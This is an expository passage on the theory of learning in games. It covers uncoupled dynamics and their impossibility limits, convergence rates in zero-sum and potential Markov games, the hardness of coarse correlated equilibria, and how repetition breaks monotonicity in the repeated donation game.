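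The argument does not rule out slow convergence, or bounds whose constants are enormous in some games. It also depends on the unproved assumption that PPAD problems are hard, and on the updates taking little computation.

### How much the players have to tell each other

Babichenko and Rubinstein removed both conditions by counting communication instead of computation. In their setup, Alice knows only the first player's payoffs, Bob knows only the second player's, and both can compute without limit. They asked how many bits Alice and Bob have to exchange to find an approximate equilibrium.

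Under an uncoupled learning rule, players learn about each other's payoffs only through play. In a two-player game with 1,000 actions each, a round reveals two actions, or about 20 bits. If the rule converged to an equilibrium in T rounds, the players could find one by exchanging about 20T bits. A lower bound on the communication needed to find an equilibrium therefore gives a lower bound on rounds, up to a factor logarithmic in the number of actions.

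Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that, for some fixed accuracy ε, two players with N actions each must exchange at least N^ε bits to find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. With n players and two actions each, the players must exchange at least 2^(εn) bits, even if a small fraction of them need not play near-best responses. Both bounds also hold for randomised rules.

The proof again uses a line with a hidden end, but it splits the directions for following the line between the two players, so neither can follow it alone. It then builds the line into a continuous function f that leaves a point approximately in place only near the end of a line. Alice earns more the closer her point x is to Bob's point y, and Bob earns more the closer y is to f(x), so in equilibrium x and y must be near such a point. Because f depends on information split between the players, the payoffs also reward each player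 for correctly guessing the other's piece.

Finding an approximate equilibrium can take exponentially more work than checking one. To check a proposed equilibrium, each player only has to see whether it could do better by changing its own strategy, and every game has an approximate equilibrium with a short description.

The two-player bound could be weak because its exponent is an unspecified constant. If the exponent were 0.01, the bound for a game with a million actions per player would be barely more than one bit. Alice could also send Bob her whole table of N² payoffs, so communication that grows as a power of N is not large relative to the size of the game. The bound still shows that Nash equilibria are harder to reach than CCEs, which Hedge reaches in a number of rounds that grows only with log N. Players can reach an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of about 0.382 using a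 number of bits polynomial in log N, so the bound can apply only to smaller errors. The n-player bound is much more restrictive, although it is also only a power of the size of the payoff table, which has n2ⁿ entries.

| Limit | Can players know each other's payoffs? | Can they use memory and randomness? | What the limit rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatching game | No | No | Stable convergence at any speed |
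| Loop of equilibria | Yes | No | Convergence that survives tiny errors |
| PPAD-completeness | Yes | Yes | Polynomial rates with cheap updates, if PPAD problems are hard |
| Communication | No | Yes | Fewer than N^ε or 2^(εn) rounds, up to logarithms |

### Random search

Memory and randomness make it possible to converge to a pure Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. Suppose each player repeats its action if the joint action was the same in the last two rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise, it picks an action at random. Play can then settle only on a joint action that nobody wants to leave, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006) that random experimentation and two rounds of memory are enough to reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that has one.

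This is exhaustive search. The players have to hit the equilibrium by chance twice in a row. If there is only one pure equilibrium, the number of rounds this takes is about the square of the number of joint actions. With two actions each, ten players need about a million rounds and twenty players about a trillion. Other randomised rules approach mixed equilibria, some even when players see only their own payoffs. But according to Babichenko and Rubinstein, all known uncoupled rules that reach approximate equilibria in general games also use exhaustive search.

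One round of memory is not enough, for much the same reason as in the mismatching game. A player who is best-responding has to keep the same action, because the others' payoffs might make the current joint action an equilibrium. Some games have a cycle of joint actions in which only one player wants to move at each step, and that move always leads to the next joint action in the cycle. Players who start there never leave, even if there is a pure equilibrium elsewhere. *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues, 2014) shows how much memory suffices. For randomised rules, one round is enough in all games of a given size only if there are two players and one of them has just two actions. Deterministic rules always need more than one round, and three rounds are enough for every game.

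### Extra internal state

Memory can also help without random search. In the mismatching game, suppose each player follows its gradient but responds to the next player's predicted strategy half a unit of time ahead, assuming that player keeps its current velocity. All three eigenvalues then have real part −1, so every small deviation from equilibrium shrinks about 2.7-fold per unit of time. A player can estimate this trend from its own payoffs, but only by storing something besides its current strategy.

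Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, call rules with such extra variables "higher-order". They proved that, under a mild regularity condition, for any isolated equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, some higher-order uncoupled rule converges to it from nearby starting points. The same rule still works if the payoffs change slightly. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem therefore depends on the rules having no extra variables, as well as on their being uncoupled.

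But the result is local, and the rule has to suit the game. Toonsi and Shamma constructed pairs of four-player games in which any rule that is stable in one game is unstable in the other. Both games use the same payoff matrices, but in one the players form a circle and each plays against the next, while in the other they form two separate pairs. Each player sees only its own payoffs, so its rule is the same in both games. Changing the connections between players swaps an odd number of columns in the Jacobian, which reverses the sign of its determinant. A stable equilibrium requires one particular sign, so the same rule can't be stable in both games.

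Some equilibria also require the learner to behave oddly. The mixed equilibrium of chicken, for example, can be stabilised only if the learner's extra variables are unstable on their own. Such a learner might not settle on its best action even if its payoffs never changed.

### Typical games

The impossibility theorems concern worst cases, and most games may be easier. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple uncoupled rule. In each round, each player switches to a best response to the last joint action with some fixed probability, and otherwise repeats its action. The games are drawn at random, with every ranking of outcomes without ties equally likely. If the number of actions per player is small enough relative to the number of players, the rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in all but a fraction of the games that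 have one, and that fraction shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows.

In these games, a chain of best responses leads from every joint action that is not an equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. With many players, a typical joint action has many such chains leading in and out, so dead ends like the cycle above are rare.

*Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) shows that the result changes when the number of actions grows and the number of players stays fixed. Among games with a pure equilibrium, about 1.3% of three-player games lack this property in the limit, as do about 0.002% of four-player games and nearly all two-player games. A two-player game without ties can still always be solved with one round of memory if a dissatisfied player picks any action at random instead of a best response.

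Johnston and colleagues did not prove a rate, and they expect the rule to take exponential time. About 37% of large random games have no pure equilibrium for the rule to find. Potential games, which include standard models of traffic congestion, make up a vanishing share of random games, so a result about "typical" games is weak evidence about the games people have reason to study.

### Where a fast rate can come from

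Hart and Mas-Colell half-seriously proposed a "Coordination Conservation Law", according to which coordination must appear in either the equilibrium concept or the learning process. For CCEs, it appears in the concept, which allows correlated actions. The set of CCEs is also convex, so it has no holes, and linear programming can find a CCE from the payoff table in polynomial time. So none of the obstacles in this section rules out fast convergence to CCEs.

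Researchers who want a Nash equilibrium have to restrict the class of games instead. Knowing the class can make up for not knowing the other players' payoffs. For example, a player in a two-player zero-sum game who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's, and the equilibria form a convex set that linear programming can find. Learning can still be slow in a special class, as it was for fictitious play and Hedge in the spiral game. Even a CCE, the weaker target, is PPAD-hard to compute in discounted games with a changing state if strategies may depend only on the current state.

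## What changes when actions affect a shared state?

A stage game starts afresh in every round, but in many real situations, actions affect later rounds. For example, a fishing boat that takes a large catch today leaves fewer fish for every boat tomorrow. Markov games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as "stochastic games", add a state to the stage game. In each round, the players see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the joint action determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process (MDP), and one with a single state is a stage game played many times.

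Suppose two boats share a lake, and each can fish lightly or heavily. If the lake is healthy, the chance that it is depleted next season is 0 if both fish lightly, 0.4 if one fishes heavily and 0.8 if both do. If boat 2 fishes heavily with probability q, boat 1 faces a risk of 0.4q when it fishes lightly and 0.4 + 0.4q when it fishes heavily. While q is fixed, boat 1 is in an ordinary MDP, and single-agent theory applies. But boat 2 is also learning, so q can change. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, boat 1's risk from fishing lightly rises from 0.04 to 0.36. This changes the MDP that boat 1 is trying to solve, but boat 1 can observe only that the lake is depleted more often.

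Many rates for stage games also rely on an averaging argument that fails when there are states. Suppose a reward of 1 requires the right action in two successive states. A player who gets both right in half of the episodes and both wrong in the other half earns 1/2 on average. Averaging those two policies state by state gives a policy that picks the right action with probability 1/2 in each state, and so earns only 1/4. Bounds on average performance therefore do not transfer to the average policy.

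How much of the theory survives depends on how the players' interests are related.

### Zero-sum games without monotonicity

Shapley proved that each state in a two-player zero-sum Markov game has a single equilibrium value, and that some equilibrium uses stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. His construction turns every state into a matrix game, where the payoff of a joint action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The state values are correct when each one equals the value of the matrix game at that state.

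Zero-sum matrix games are monotone, which is why extragradient and optimistic updates approach their equilibria, but zero-sum Markov games generally are not monotone. Daskalakis and colleagues, who introduced the minimax mismatch coefficient, show this with a one-state game that can end after any round. In the following instance, each entry is what the row player pays the column player.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Chance that the game ends |
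|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −1 | 0.1 | 1/2 |
| Row 2 | −0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The only equilibrium is row 2 and column 2. Suppose the players currently choose row 1 and column 1. The row player then collects 1 per round for two rounds on average, partly because row 1 keeps the game going. Its gradient pushes it away from row 2 with a strength of 3.8, while the column player's gradient pushes that player towards column 2 with a strength of only 2.2. The combined gradients therefore point away from the equilibrium, which can't happen in a monotone game, so the proof that extragradient gets closer to the equilibrium with every step fails here. Extragradient still converged in simulations that started from this joint action, but Daskalakis and colleagues had no proof of convergence and left the question open.

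### A slow learner and a fast learner

Half of the single-agent argument does carry over. Daskalakis and colleagues show that gradient domination holds for each player against any fixed policy of the other. Let ζ be the smallest probability that the game ends in any round, which plays the role of 1 − γ, and let C be the minimax mismatch coefficient. Each player's gain from switching to a best response is at most C/ζ times its largest first-order gain, plus a term for exploration. So if both players' gradients are small, their policies are close to a Nash equilibrium.

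What is missing, as in the xy game, is a reason for the gradients to become small. Daskalakis and colleagues solve this by giving the players very different step sizes. The fast player stays close to a best response to the slow player's current policy x. The slow player is then in effect minimising

Φ(x) = maximum over y of V(x, y),

which is a fixed function of its own policy. This restores the fixed objective that single-agent proofs need.

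In the earlier example with payoff xy, where both variables lie between −1 and 1, the fast maximiser soon reaches y = 1 if x is positive and y = −1 if x is negative. The slow minimiser therefore faces Φ(x) = |x| and moves towards 0. With a step-size ratio of 10,000, x ends up within about 0.01 of 0, but y never settles because it swings from one end of its range to the other whenever x crosses 0. The theorem likewise bounds only the slow player's error, averaged over all episodes. Getting a good policy for the other player requires swapping the players' roles and running the method again.

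For a target error ε, the slow player's step size is proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player's to ε⁶. With ε = 0.1 and equal constants, the slow player's steps are about 32,000 times smaller. The number of episodes is polynomial in 1/ε, the mismatch coefficient, the numbers of states and actions, and 1/ζ, but Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to make it small. The players must also agree beforehand which one is slow. Apart from this, each uses only its own actions and rewards and the states it visits.

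Anne Condon showed in 1990 that in a simple class of these games, learning can cycle if both players improve their policies independently, or if both always play best responses. But it converges if one player improves its policy step by step while the other plays best responses.

### One uninterrupted trajectory

The episodes in that theorem restart from a random state, and the guarantee does not cover the policies in use at any particular moment. Later work removes both limitations by studying a single run in which the state evolves without resets and requiring the current policies to converge. Each player sees the states, its own actions and its own payoffs.

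Zhang compares the known rates for this kind of feedback in terms of t, the number of observed transitions. The rows differ in which policies their guarantees cover.

| Date | What the guarantee covers | Duality gap | Extra rounds to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Final policies, with high probability | t^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |
| 2023 | Policies in every round, with high probability | t^(−1/(9+ν)) for any fixed ν > 0 | More than 512 times as many |
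| 2024 | Final policies, in expectation | t^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |
| October 2026 | Policies in every round, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |

The 2023 rate is from Cai and colleagues, whose algorithm keeps a policy and an estimated value for every state. The value estimates average out the noise in the observed rewards, which works best if they adapt quickly. They also define the matrix game that the players are learning in each state, which works best if the estimates hardly change. Using a single estimate for both purposes requires a compromise that slows convergence.

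Zhang's algorithm, Adaptive Regularized TD Learning (ARTD), uses two estimates. After each round, both players compute a target

Y = (1−γ) × reward + γ × w(next state),

where w is the slow estimate of each state's value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 and a next state worth 0.5, the target is 0.55. A fast running average z tracks these targets for each state. The policies learn from the same targets, using a log-barrier penalty of the kind that gives the best rate in matrix games with bandit feedback.

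The slow estimate w stays fixed until the players have visited every state at least once, a period that Zhang calls a cover. At the end of a cover, w moves towards z by a limited amount. The matrix game at a rarely visited state therefore cannot change several times between two visits. The penalty also shrinks at the end of each cover, but more slowly if w is still far from z. This keeps the target accuracy of the policies within what the value estimates can support.

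If θ is the relative strength of the penalty, the learning rates late in the process are proportional to θ² for z, θ³ for the policies and θ⁴ for w. At θ = 0.01, ignoring constants, these are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸. The timescales are again separated, but now within each player, and neither player has to learn more slowly than the other. Each cover shrinks the penalty by a fraction of order θ⁴, so after n covers the penalty is of order n^(−1/4). The duality gap is proportional to the penalty, so it shrinks at the same rate.

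The theorem assumes a uniform bound on expected hitting times, meaning that there is a finite number L such that, under every pair of stationary policies, play takes at most L rounds in expectation to get from any state s to any state s′. The players don't need to know L.

This form of coverage is demanding because it has to hold for every pair of policies, including bad ones. It fails if one player can keep the game out of some state forever, or if a state can never recur, like a chess position after a capture. The minimax mismatch coefficient, by contrast, only concerns play in which one player best-responds. L must also be at least the number of states minus 1, and it can be far larger. For example, in a chain of 21 states where a player can limit the chance of stepping forward to 1/4, with a step back otherwise, getting from the first state to the last takes about 10 billion rounds on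 average.

Up to logarithms and a universal constant, ARTD's duality gap after t rounds is at most

(A + B)(L + 1)^(1/4) / ((1−γ)^(9/4) t^(1/4)),

where A and B are the players' numbers of actions. With two actions each, γ = 0.9 and L = 20, and with the constant and the logarithms left out, this falls below 10, the largest possible gap, after about 540 million rounds. It reaches 1 after about 5 trillion. A matrix game is a Markov game with one state, so the lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues applies here too, and the exponent of 1/4 cannot be improved without more feedback.

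ARTD also finds the best response to an opponent whose policy converges, even if the opponent uses a different algorithm, although Zhang gives no rate for this. Two ARTD players exchange no information, but they rely on the game being zero-sum. This lets each infer the other's payoff from its own, so both compute identical copies of z, w and the penalty.

### Games with a shared potential

The single-agent argument carries over almost unchanged to Markov potential games. In these games, whenever one player alone changes its policy, a shared function Φ of the joint policy changes by exactly as much as that player's value.

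If the players all follow their own gradients, each follows its part of the gradient of Φ, so together they do gradient ascent on a single fixed function. With a small step size, Φ rises at every step, as V does for a single learner, so the gradient must become small at some point. Gradient domination then makes every player's possible gain small. With exact gradients, the players come within ε of a Nash equilibrium in O(1/ε²) iterations.

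This guarantee covers only the best iterate. Φ can also have several local maxima with different values, unlike the value of an MDP, so the players may end up at a poor equilibrium.

A game with a changing state may have no potential even if each state is a potential game by itself. Suppose player 1 earns 1 in state A, player 2 earns 1 in state B, and their actions don't affect these rewards. Each state is then a potential game. But if the next state is A when the players' actions match and B when they differ, the players are playing matching pennies, which has no potential. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) rules this out by assuming that each player has its own state that only it can influence, and that at every step one shared function captures how a change in any player's own state or action affects that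 player's reward. The paper also studies players who receive only noisy observations of their states. If old observations lose their relevance quickly enough, policies that use a short window of recent history are nearly optimal, and the complexity of learning an approximate equilibrium is quasi-polynomial.

*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) collects the known rates. The last column leaves out constants, including the number of players and measures of coverage.

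| Method | What players see | Iterations for error ε | For ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Exact gradients | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Natural policy gradient | Exact gradients | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Natural policy gradient, gap condition (2023) | Exact gradients | 1/ε | 100 |
| Policy gradient (2022) | Samples | 1/ε⁶ | 1 trillion |
| Policy gradient, different update (2022) | Samples | 1/ε⁵ | 10 billion |
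| Policy gradient, reduced variance (2022) | Samples | 1/ε^4.5 | 1 billion |

The gap condition for the 1/ε rate requires, roughly, that the best action in each state is better than the second best by a fixed margin. Without this condition, natural policy gradient loses some of the advantage it has with a single learner, where its rate does not depend on the starting policy. One of the bounds of Sahitaj and colleagues for several learners contains 1/c, where c is the lowest probability with which players choose an optimal action. The same constant slowed down softmax policy gradient. Adding a log-barrier penalty removes c from the bound.

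Few real games have an exact potential. In a Markov α-potential game, the change in a player's value after a unilateral change of policy may differ from the change in the potential Φ by up to α. If each player's reward is within 0.01 of a common team reward and γ = 0.9, each player's value is within 0.1 of the team's value, so α is at most 0.2.

*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) bounds the time-averaged gap, the largest gain available to any player averaged over all T rounds. If the players hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, the bound falls like T^(−1/4). If they update after every observation, and only in the state they have just visited, it falls like T^(−2/15). Halving the bound takes about 16 times as many rounds in the first case and 181 times as many in the second.

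These bounds avoid the mismatch coefficient, which can grow with the number of states, but they include terms that never shrink, however long the players learn. One depends on α, and another on how much one player can change the next state's probabilities by switching actions. The bounds are informative for a driver among thousands on a road network, but much less so for two boats on a lake.

### Why small regret is hard when interests differ

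Computing a Nash equilibrium is generally intractable in general-sum Markov games, because it is already intractable in single-stage games, which are a special case. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a more realistic target. If each episode has H steps, a planner who knows the game can find a CCE in polynomial time by working backwards. The planner finds a CCE for every state at the last step, uses its payoffs as the values of those states, and repeats this for each earlier step.

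In a stage game, independent learners can reach a CCE by keeping their regret small. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) showed that this approach does not carry over to Markov games. There, regret compares a player with the best single policy in hindsight, which may react to everything that has happened so far in the episode.

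As in a stage game, the average play of independent learners over T episodes is a mixture of T uncorrelated joint policies, with the episode number as the shared signal. In a stage game, a deviating player must choose an action without knowing that number, but in a Markov game it can infer it from the opponent's behaviour. Suppose the opponent chooses action 1 with probability 0.9 in half of the episodes and with probability 0.1 in the other half. After the deviator sees action 1 three times in a row, the odds are 729 to 1 that the episode is of the first kind, and the deviator can play a best response for the rest of it.

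So the mixture is stable only if knowing the episode number would not help, which is the case if the policies in it are themselves close to Nash equilibria. The traffic light in chicken passes this test, because each of its two outcomes is a Nash equilibrium. Foster and colleagues turn this into a proof:

1. Take a two-player stage game whose Nash equilibria are hard to find, and build a Markov game in which the players play it H times per episode. The state records the last joint action.
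2. Suppose an algorithm produces T policies for each player with small regret.
3. A deviator can use a standard prediction method, Vovk's aggregating algorithm, to guess the opponent's current strategy. After a number of steps of order log T/ε², its guesses are accurate to within ε on average.
4. If none of the T policies were close to a Nash equilibrium at any step, some player could gain a lot in this way, which contradicts the small regret.
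5. At least one of the policies therefore contains an approximate Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and a computer can find it by checking them all.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can produce such policies unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. This holds even when there are only two players, the algorithm knows the game, and one computer controls both players.

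The two-player version covers policies that depend only on the current step and state. With more complex policies, players could detect a deviator and punish it. To rule this out, Foster and colleagues add a third player who advises one of the others to switch to a particular action. The adviser earns whatever that player would gain by switching, and the advised player loses the same amount. Some advice always earns at least zero, so the others cannot punish the adviser for deviating. It is not known whether the problem is also hard for two players with complex policies.

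Another result shows, without any assumption about computation, that in an unknown game with m players, any algorithm needs exponentially many queries to the game in m unless it runs for exponentially many episodes. In stage games, however, a bandit learner's regret bound need not grow with the number of players.

Anagnostides, Kalavasis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria and Lower Bounds*, applied the decoding argument to extensive-form games such as poker. Under a stronger hardness assumption, they showed that if the game tree has N nodes and each update takes polynomial time, the players need at least about 2^√(log₂ N) rounds to reach a certain constant level of average regret. For a tree with a million nodes, this is only about 22 rounds. They also note that polynomial algorithms exist for Markov games if deviations may depend only on the current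 state. But the best responses in Foster and colleagues' proof are so profitable because they exploit what the opponent reveals during the episode, which those deviations can't do.

### A new signal at every step

Two algorithms reach a CCE in polynomial time, V-learning and SPoCMAR. Both rely on shared randomness.

In V-learning, every player first learns independently. At each step and state, it runs a bandit rule whose payoffs combine its own reward with its estimate of the next state's value. Foster and colleagues report that the number of episodes is polynomial in H, the number of states and the number of actions, and proportional to 1/ε². The policies played during these episodes do not have small regret, unless PPAD problems are easy. The CCE comes from a second phase, in which the players replay parts of their history. At each step, they use common random bits to pick one past episode,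 and each plays the strategy it used in that episode at the current state.

The common draw changes at every step, so by the time a deviator has inferred which episode the others are replaying, they have moved on to another one. Writing the resulting policy as a mixture of independent policies may take as many as K^(KHS+1) of them, where K is the number of learning episodes and S the number of states. The logarithm of that number is still much larger than H, so an episode is far too short for the deviator in step 3.

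SPoCMAR relies on common random bits during learning as well. The policy it produces draws a joint action at each step from a distribution that depends only on the step and the state, so the players' actions can be correlated. In both cases the guarantee is for a CCE, so it only covers deviations chosen without seeing the shared draws.

### Learning without a shared signal

Yorulmaz and colleagues asked in September 2026 how well players can do with no shared randomness at all. Their algorithm runs an optimistic rule, similar to Optimistic Hedge, separately for every state and step. Under full feedback, it reaches a CCE with an error of order

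T^(−3/(3H+1))

after T episodes of H steps, and the CCE withstands deviations that react to the history. With H = 1, the rate is T^(−3/4). With H = 10, it is T^(−3/31), and an error of 0.1 takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ episodes if one ignores constants.

The exponent follows from how the steps of an episode interact. A player's regret is a sum of local regrets, one for each step, weighted by how often the deviating policy would reach each history. These weights shift when the other players change what they do earlier in the episode. Let ηₕ be the step size at step h of the episode. For an average error of ε, the proof needs three conditions, up to constants:

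- The weights must shift slowly compared with learning at step h, so ηₕ₋₁ can be at most ε times ηₕ.
- The payoffs must be predictable enough for the optimistic forecast to help, so η at the last step can be at most ε^(1/3).
- Learning at the first step must get far enough from its starting point, so T must be at least 1/(εη₁).

Together, these give η₁ = ε^(H−2/3) and T = ε^(−(H+1/3)). For H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the step size grows tenfold with each step of the episode, from about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the first to about 0.5 at the last. This is timescale separation again, now with H timescales, each of which multiplies the number of episodes by 1/ε.

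The constants make the guarantee much worse. With two players, two actions each, H = 10 and costs between 0 and 1 at every step, the theorem requires more than 10⁵⁶ episodes for an error of 0.1, even with the best choice of base step size. Yorulmaz and colleagues also simulated four small games, including a congestion game and a three-player public-goods game, and the CCE error fell in all four within 1,000 episodes. These simulations are weak evidence about the worst case, but they suggest that the bound is far too pessimistic for simple games.

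If players see only their own trajectories, they have to hold their policies fixed for blocks of episodes while they estimate payoffs. This adds a polynomial factor and a coverage condition, which requires the players to reach every state of each step with at least some fixed probability whenever they all explore every action a little.

Discounting helps because distant rewards hardly matter, so the players can cut off the game after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). T then grows like (1/ε) raised to a power of order log(1/ε), which is called quasi-polynomial growth. For ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, a discount factor of γ = 0.5 requires 6 steps and about 170 million episodes, while γ = 0.9 requires 51 steps and about 10⁶⁷ episodes.

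Yorulmaz and colleagues also show that a polynomial-time method is unlikely. If some PPAD problems take exponential time, then for every fixed discount factor there is an error level, shrinking polynomially with the size of the game, that no polynomial-time algorithm can reach with a polynomially long list of independent policies. The proof adapts the reduction of Foster and colleagues, so it also applies to a central planner who has to produce such a list. This lower bound is on computing time, and a gap remains between it and the quasi-polynomial algorithm.

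The difficulty can disappear when each player has its own state that only its own actions affect. Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, studies such games and lets rewards depend on everybody's states and actions, as when wireless transmitters compete for a channel. If the others' policies stay fixed, a player's long-run average reward is linear in how often it visits each of its own states and takes each action there. This is the same linearity that makes averaging work in stage games. Every player's average regret falls like T^(−1/2), up to logarithms, although players see only their own states and payoffs. The time needed depends on how long each player takes to cover its own states. With ten players and ten states each, each player has 10 states to cover, instead of 10 billion joint states.

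However, the benchmark is the best stationary policy in hindsight, whose actions depend only on the player's own current state. Like the algorithms that Anagnostides and colleagues mention, this algorithm has no guarantee against a deviator who observes how the others play and responds.

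## Which assumptions fail in repeated games?

Two petrol stations that reset their prices every morning play the same stage game each day, with no shared resource to deplete. Only their knowledge of past play changes. But if they react to the past, the history of play acts as a state, and the theory of Markov games applies.

### The history as a state

Liu and colleagues formalize this for players whose choices depend only on the last M rounds. The state is the list of the last M joint actions. Each round adds the newest joint action and drops the oldest. Each player's reward is its stage-game payoff, whatever the state. With two players and two actions each, there are 4ᴹ states, or 4 states with one round of memory and 16 with two.

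A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. In a prisoner's dilemma, it consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one after each of CC, CD, DC and DD (own action first), plus a probability for the opening round. Always-defect is (0, 0, 0, 0) and tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) also lists grim trigger, (1, 0, 0, 0), which cooperates until either player defects and then defects forever, and win-stay lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1), which cooperates if both players chose the same action in the previous round.

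Against an opponent who plays a fixed memory-one strategy, a player faces an ordinary Markov decision process with four states, and single-agent theory applies. In the example of the two boats, the opponent's policy changed some of the transition probabilities, but the lake also had its own dynamics. In a repeated game, the next state is just the two players' actions, so if the opponent is learning, only the payoffs stay fixed.

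The donation game is a simple prisoner's dilemma for testing the assumptions. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. A player therefore gets 2 if both cooperate, 0 if neither does, 3 if only the other player cooperates, and −1 if only the player cooperates.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

The discount factor γ is 0.9 unless the text mentions long-run averages. All numbers for this game come from direct calculation, not from a published source.

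### The folk theorem

Two always-defect players are in equilibrium because cooperating against always-defect only lowers a player's payoff. Two grim-trigger players are also in equilibrium. They cooperate forever, and with γ = 0.9 each collects 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + … = 20. A player who defects collects 3 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever γ is 1/3 or more.

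The folk theorem generalises this example. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) explains it through each player's minmax payoff, which is the best the player can achieve when all the others try to hold it down. In the donation game this is 0. For any average of stage-game outcomes that gives every player more than its minmax payoff, the players can follow a fixed schedule of joint actions with that average. If anyone departs from the schedule, the others hold that player to its minmax payoff forever. If the players are patient enough, this threat outweighs any one-off gain from departing, so the schedule is a Nash equilibrium.

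The schedule need not give both players the same payoff. Suppose player 1 always cooperates, and player 2 repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects once. Player 1 averages 1 a round and player 2 averages 2.33. If either breaks the pattern, both defect permanently. Player 1 is worst off in the round when player 2 is due to defect. Even then, cooperating is worth 8.9 in total, including later rounds, while defecting is worth 0, so player 1 keeps cooperating.

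The theorem depends on the game having no known last round. If it has one, nobody cooperates in that round, so there is nothing to protect in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Liu and colleagues note that when a stage game has a single Nash equilibrium, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of its finitely repeated version is to play that equilibrium every time. (An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the strategies are still best replies after every possible history, including histories that the players would never produce themselves.)

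### Repetition destroys monotonicity

The one-shot donation game is very easy for learners. Each player's payoff falls at a constant rate of 1 as its probability of cooperating rises, whatever the other player does. The combined gradient is therefore the same everywhere, so the monotonicity inequality holds with zero on its left side, and gradient learners with a step size of 0.1 stop cooperating within ten rounds.

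The repeated game is not monotone when the players learn memory-one strategies. If both use grim trigger, a player that lowers its probability of cooperating by 0.001, both in the opening round and after mutual cooperation, loses about 0.17. If both always defect, a player that raises the same two probabilities by 0.001 loses 0.001. At each of these equilibria, the payoff gradients therefore point away from the other. The left side of the monotonicity inequality for this pair is 2 × (−170 − 1) = −342, which violates the inequality. Here 170 and 1 are the losses per unit change in probability.

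The set of equilibria also shows that the repeated game is not monotone. In a monotone game this set is convex, so the midpoint between two equilibria is also an equilibrium. The midpoint between always-defect and grim trigger is to cooperate with probability 1/2 in the opening round and after mutual cooperation, and to defect otherwise. Against an opponent who plays this strategy, defecting in the opening round earns 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 and nothing afterwards. Cooperating in the opening round and then following the midpoint strategy earns about 1.08. A player who follows the midpoint strategy throughout does each with probability 1/2, and so earns about 1.29. Always defecting earns about 0.21 more, so the midpoint is not an equilibrium.

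The midpoint does so badly because the players toss a new coin every round. If they could toss one shared coin before the game and, depending on the result, both play grim trigger or both always defect, they would expect 10 each, and neither would want to deviate. The payoff is nonlinear even for a single player facing a fixed opponent. Against grim trigger, a player that cooperates with probability 1 at the start and after mutual cooperation earns 20, and one that cooperates with probability 0 earns 3. At probability 1/2 it earns only 4.5, far below the average of 11.5.

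Gradient learners can also converge in potential games, and the one-shot donation game is a potential game. Repetition removes this property too. If the repeated game had a potential function, the deviating players' gains around any closed cycle of single-player changes would add up to zero. A counterexample cycle starts with player 1 always defecting and player 2 always cooperating.

1. Player 1 switches to tit-for-tat, and its total falls from 30 to 20.
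2. Player 2 switches to always-defect, and its total falls from 20 to 3.
3. Player 1 switches back to always-defect, and its total rises from −1 to 0.
4. Player 2 switches back to always-cooperate, and its total falls from 0 to −10.

The players are back where they began, but the changes add up to −36. The convergence theorems for monotone games and Markov potential games therefore do not cover even this small repeated game.

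### States that nobody visits

Zhang's rate for Markov games requires a finite bound on the expected number of rounds to get from any state to any other, under every pair of stationary policies. Two always-defect players never reach mutual cooperation, so no such bound exists in a repeated game.

Game theorists often assume that players make mistakes, which gives every state some chance of occurring. If each player does the opposite of what it intends with probability 0.01, two always-defect players cooperate by accident in the same round once in 10,000 rounds on average. No pair of memory-one strategies takes longer than that, on average, to reach any state. If the players remember the last M rounds, the state "mutual cooperation in each of the last M rounds" requires M such accidents in a row.

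| Rounds remembered | States | Expected rounds, 1% errors | Expected rounds, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 16 | 100 million | 10,100 |
| 3 | 64 | 1 trillion | 1 million |
| 5 | 1,024 | 10²⁰ | 10 billion |

The number of rounds Zhang's bound requires for a given accuracy is proportional to this time. So even if the theorem covered games that are not zero-sum, each extra round of memory would multiply that number by about 10,000 at an error rate of 1%. A researcher with a simulator could avoid this by starting play after randomly chosen histories, which limits the single-agent mismatch coefficient to the number of states, but players in a real repeated game cannot choose the history they start from.

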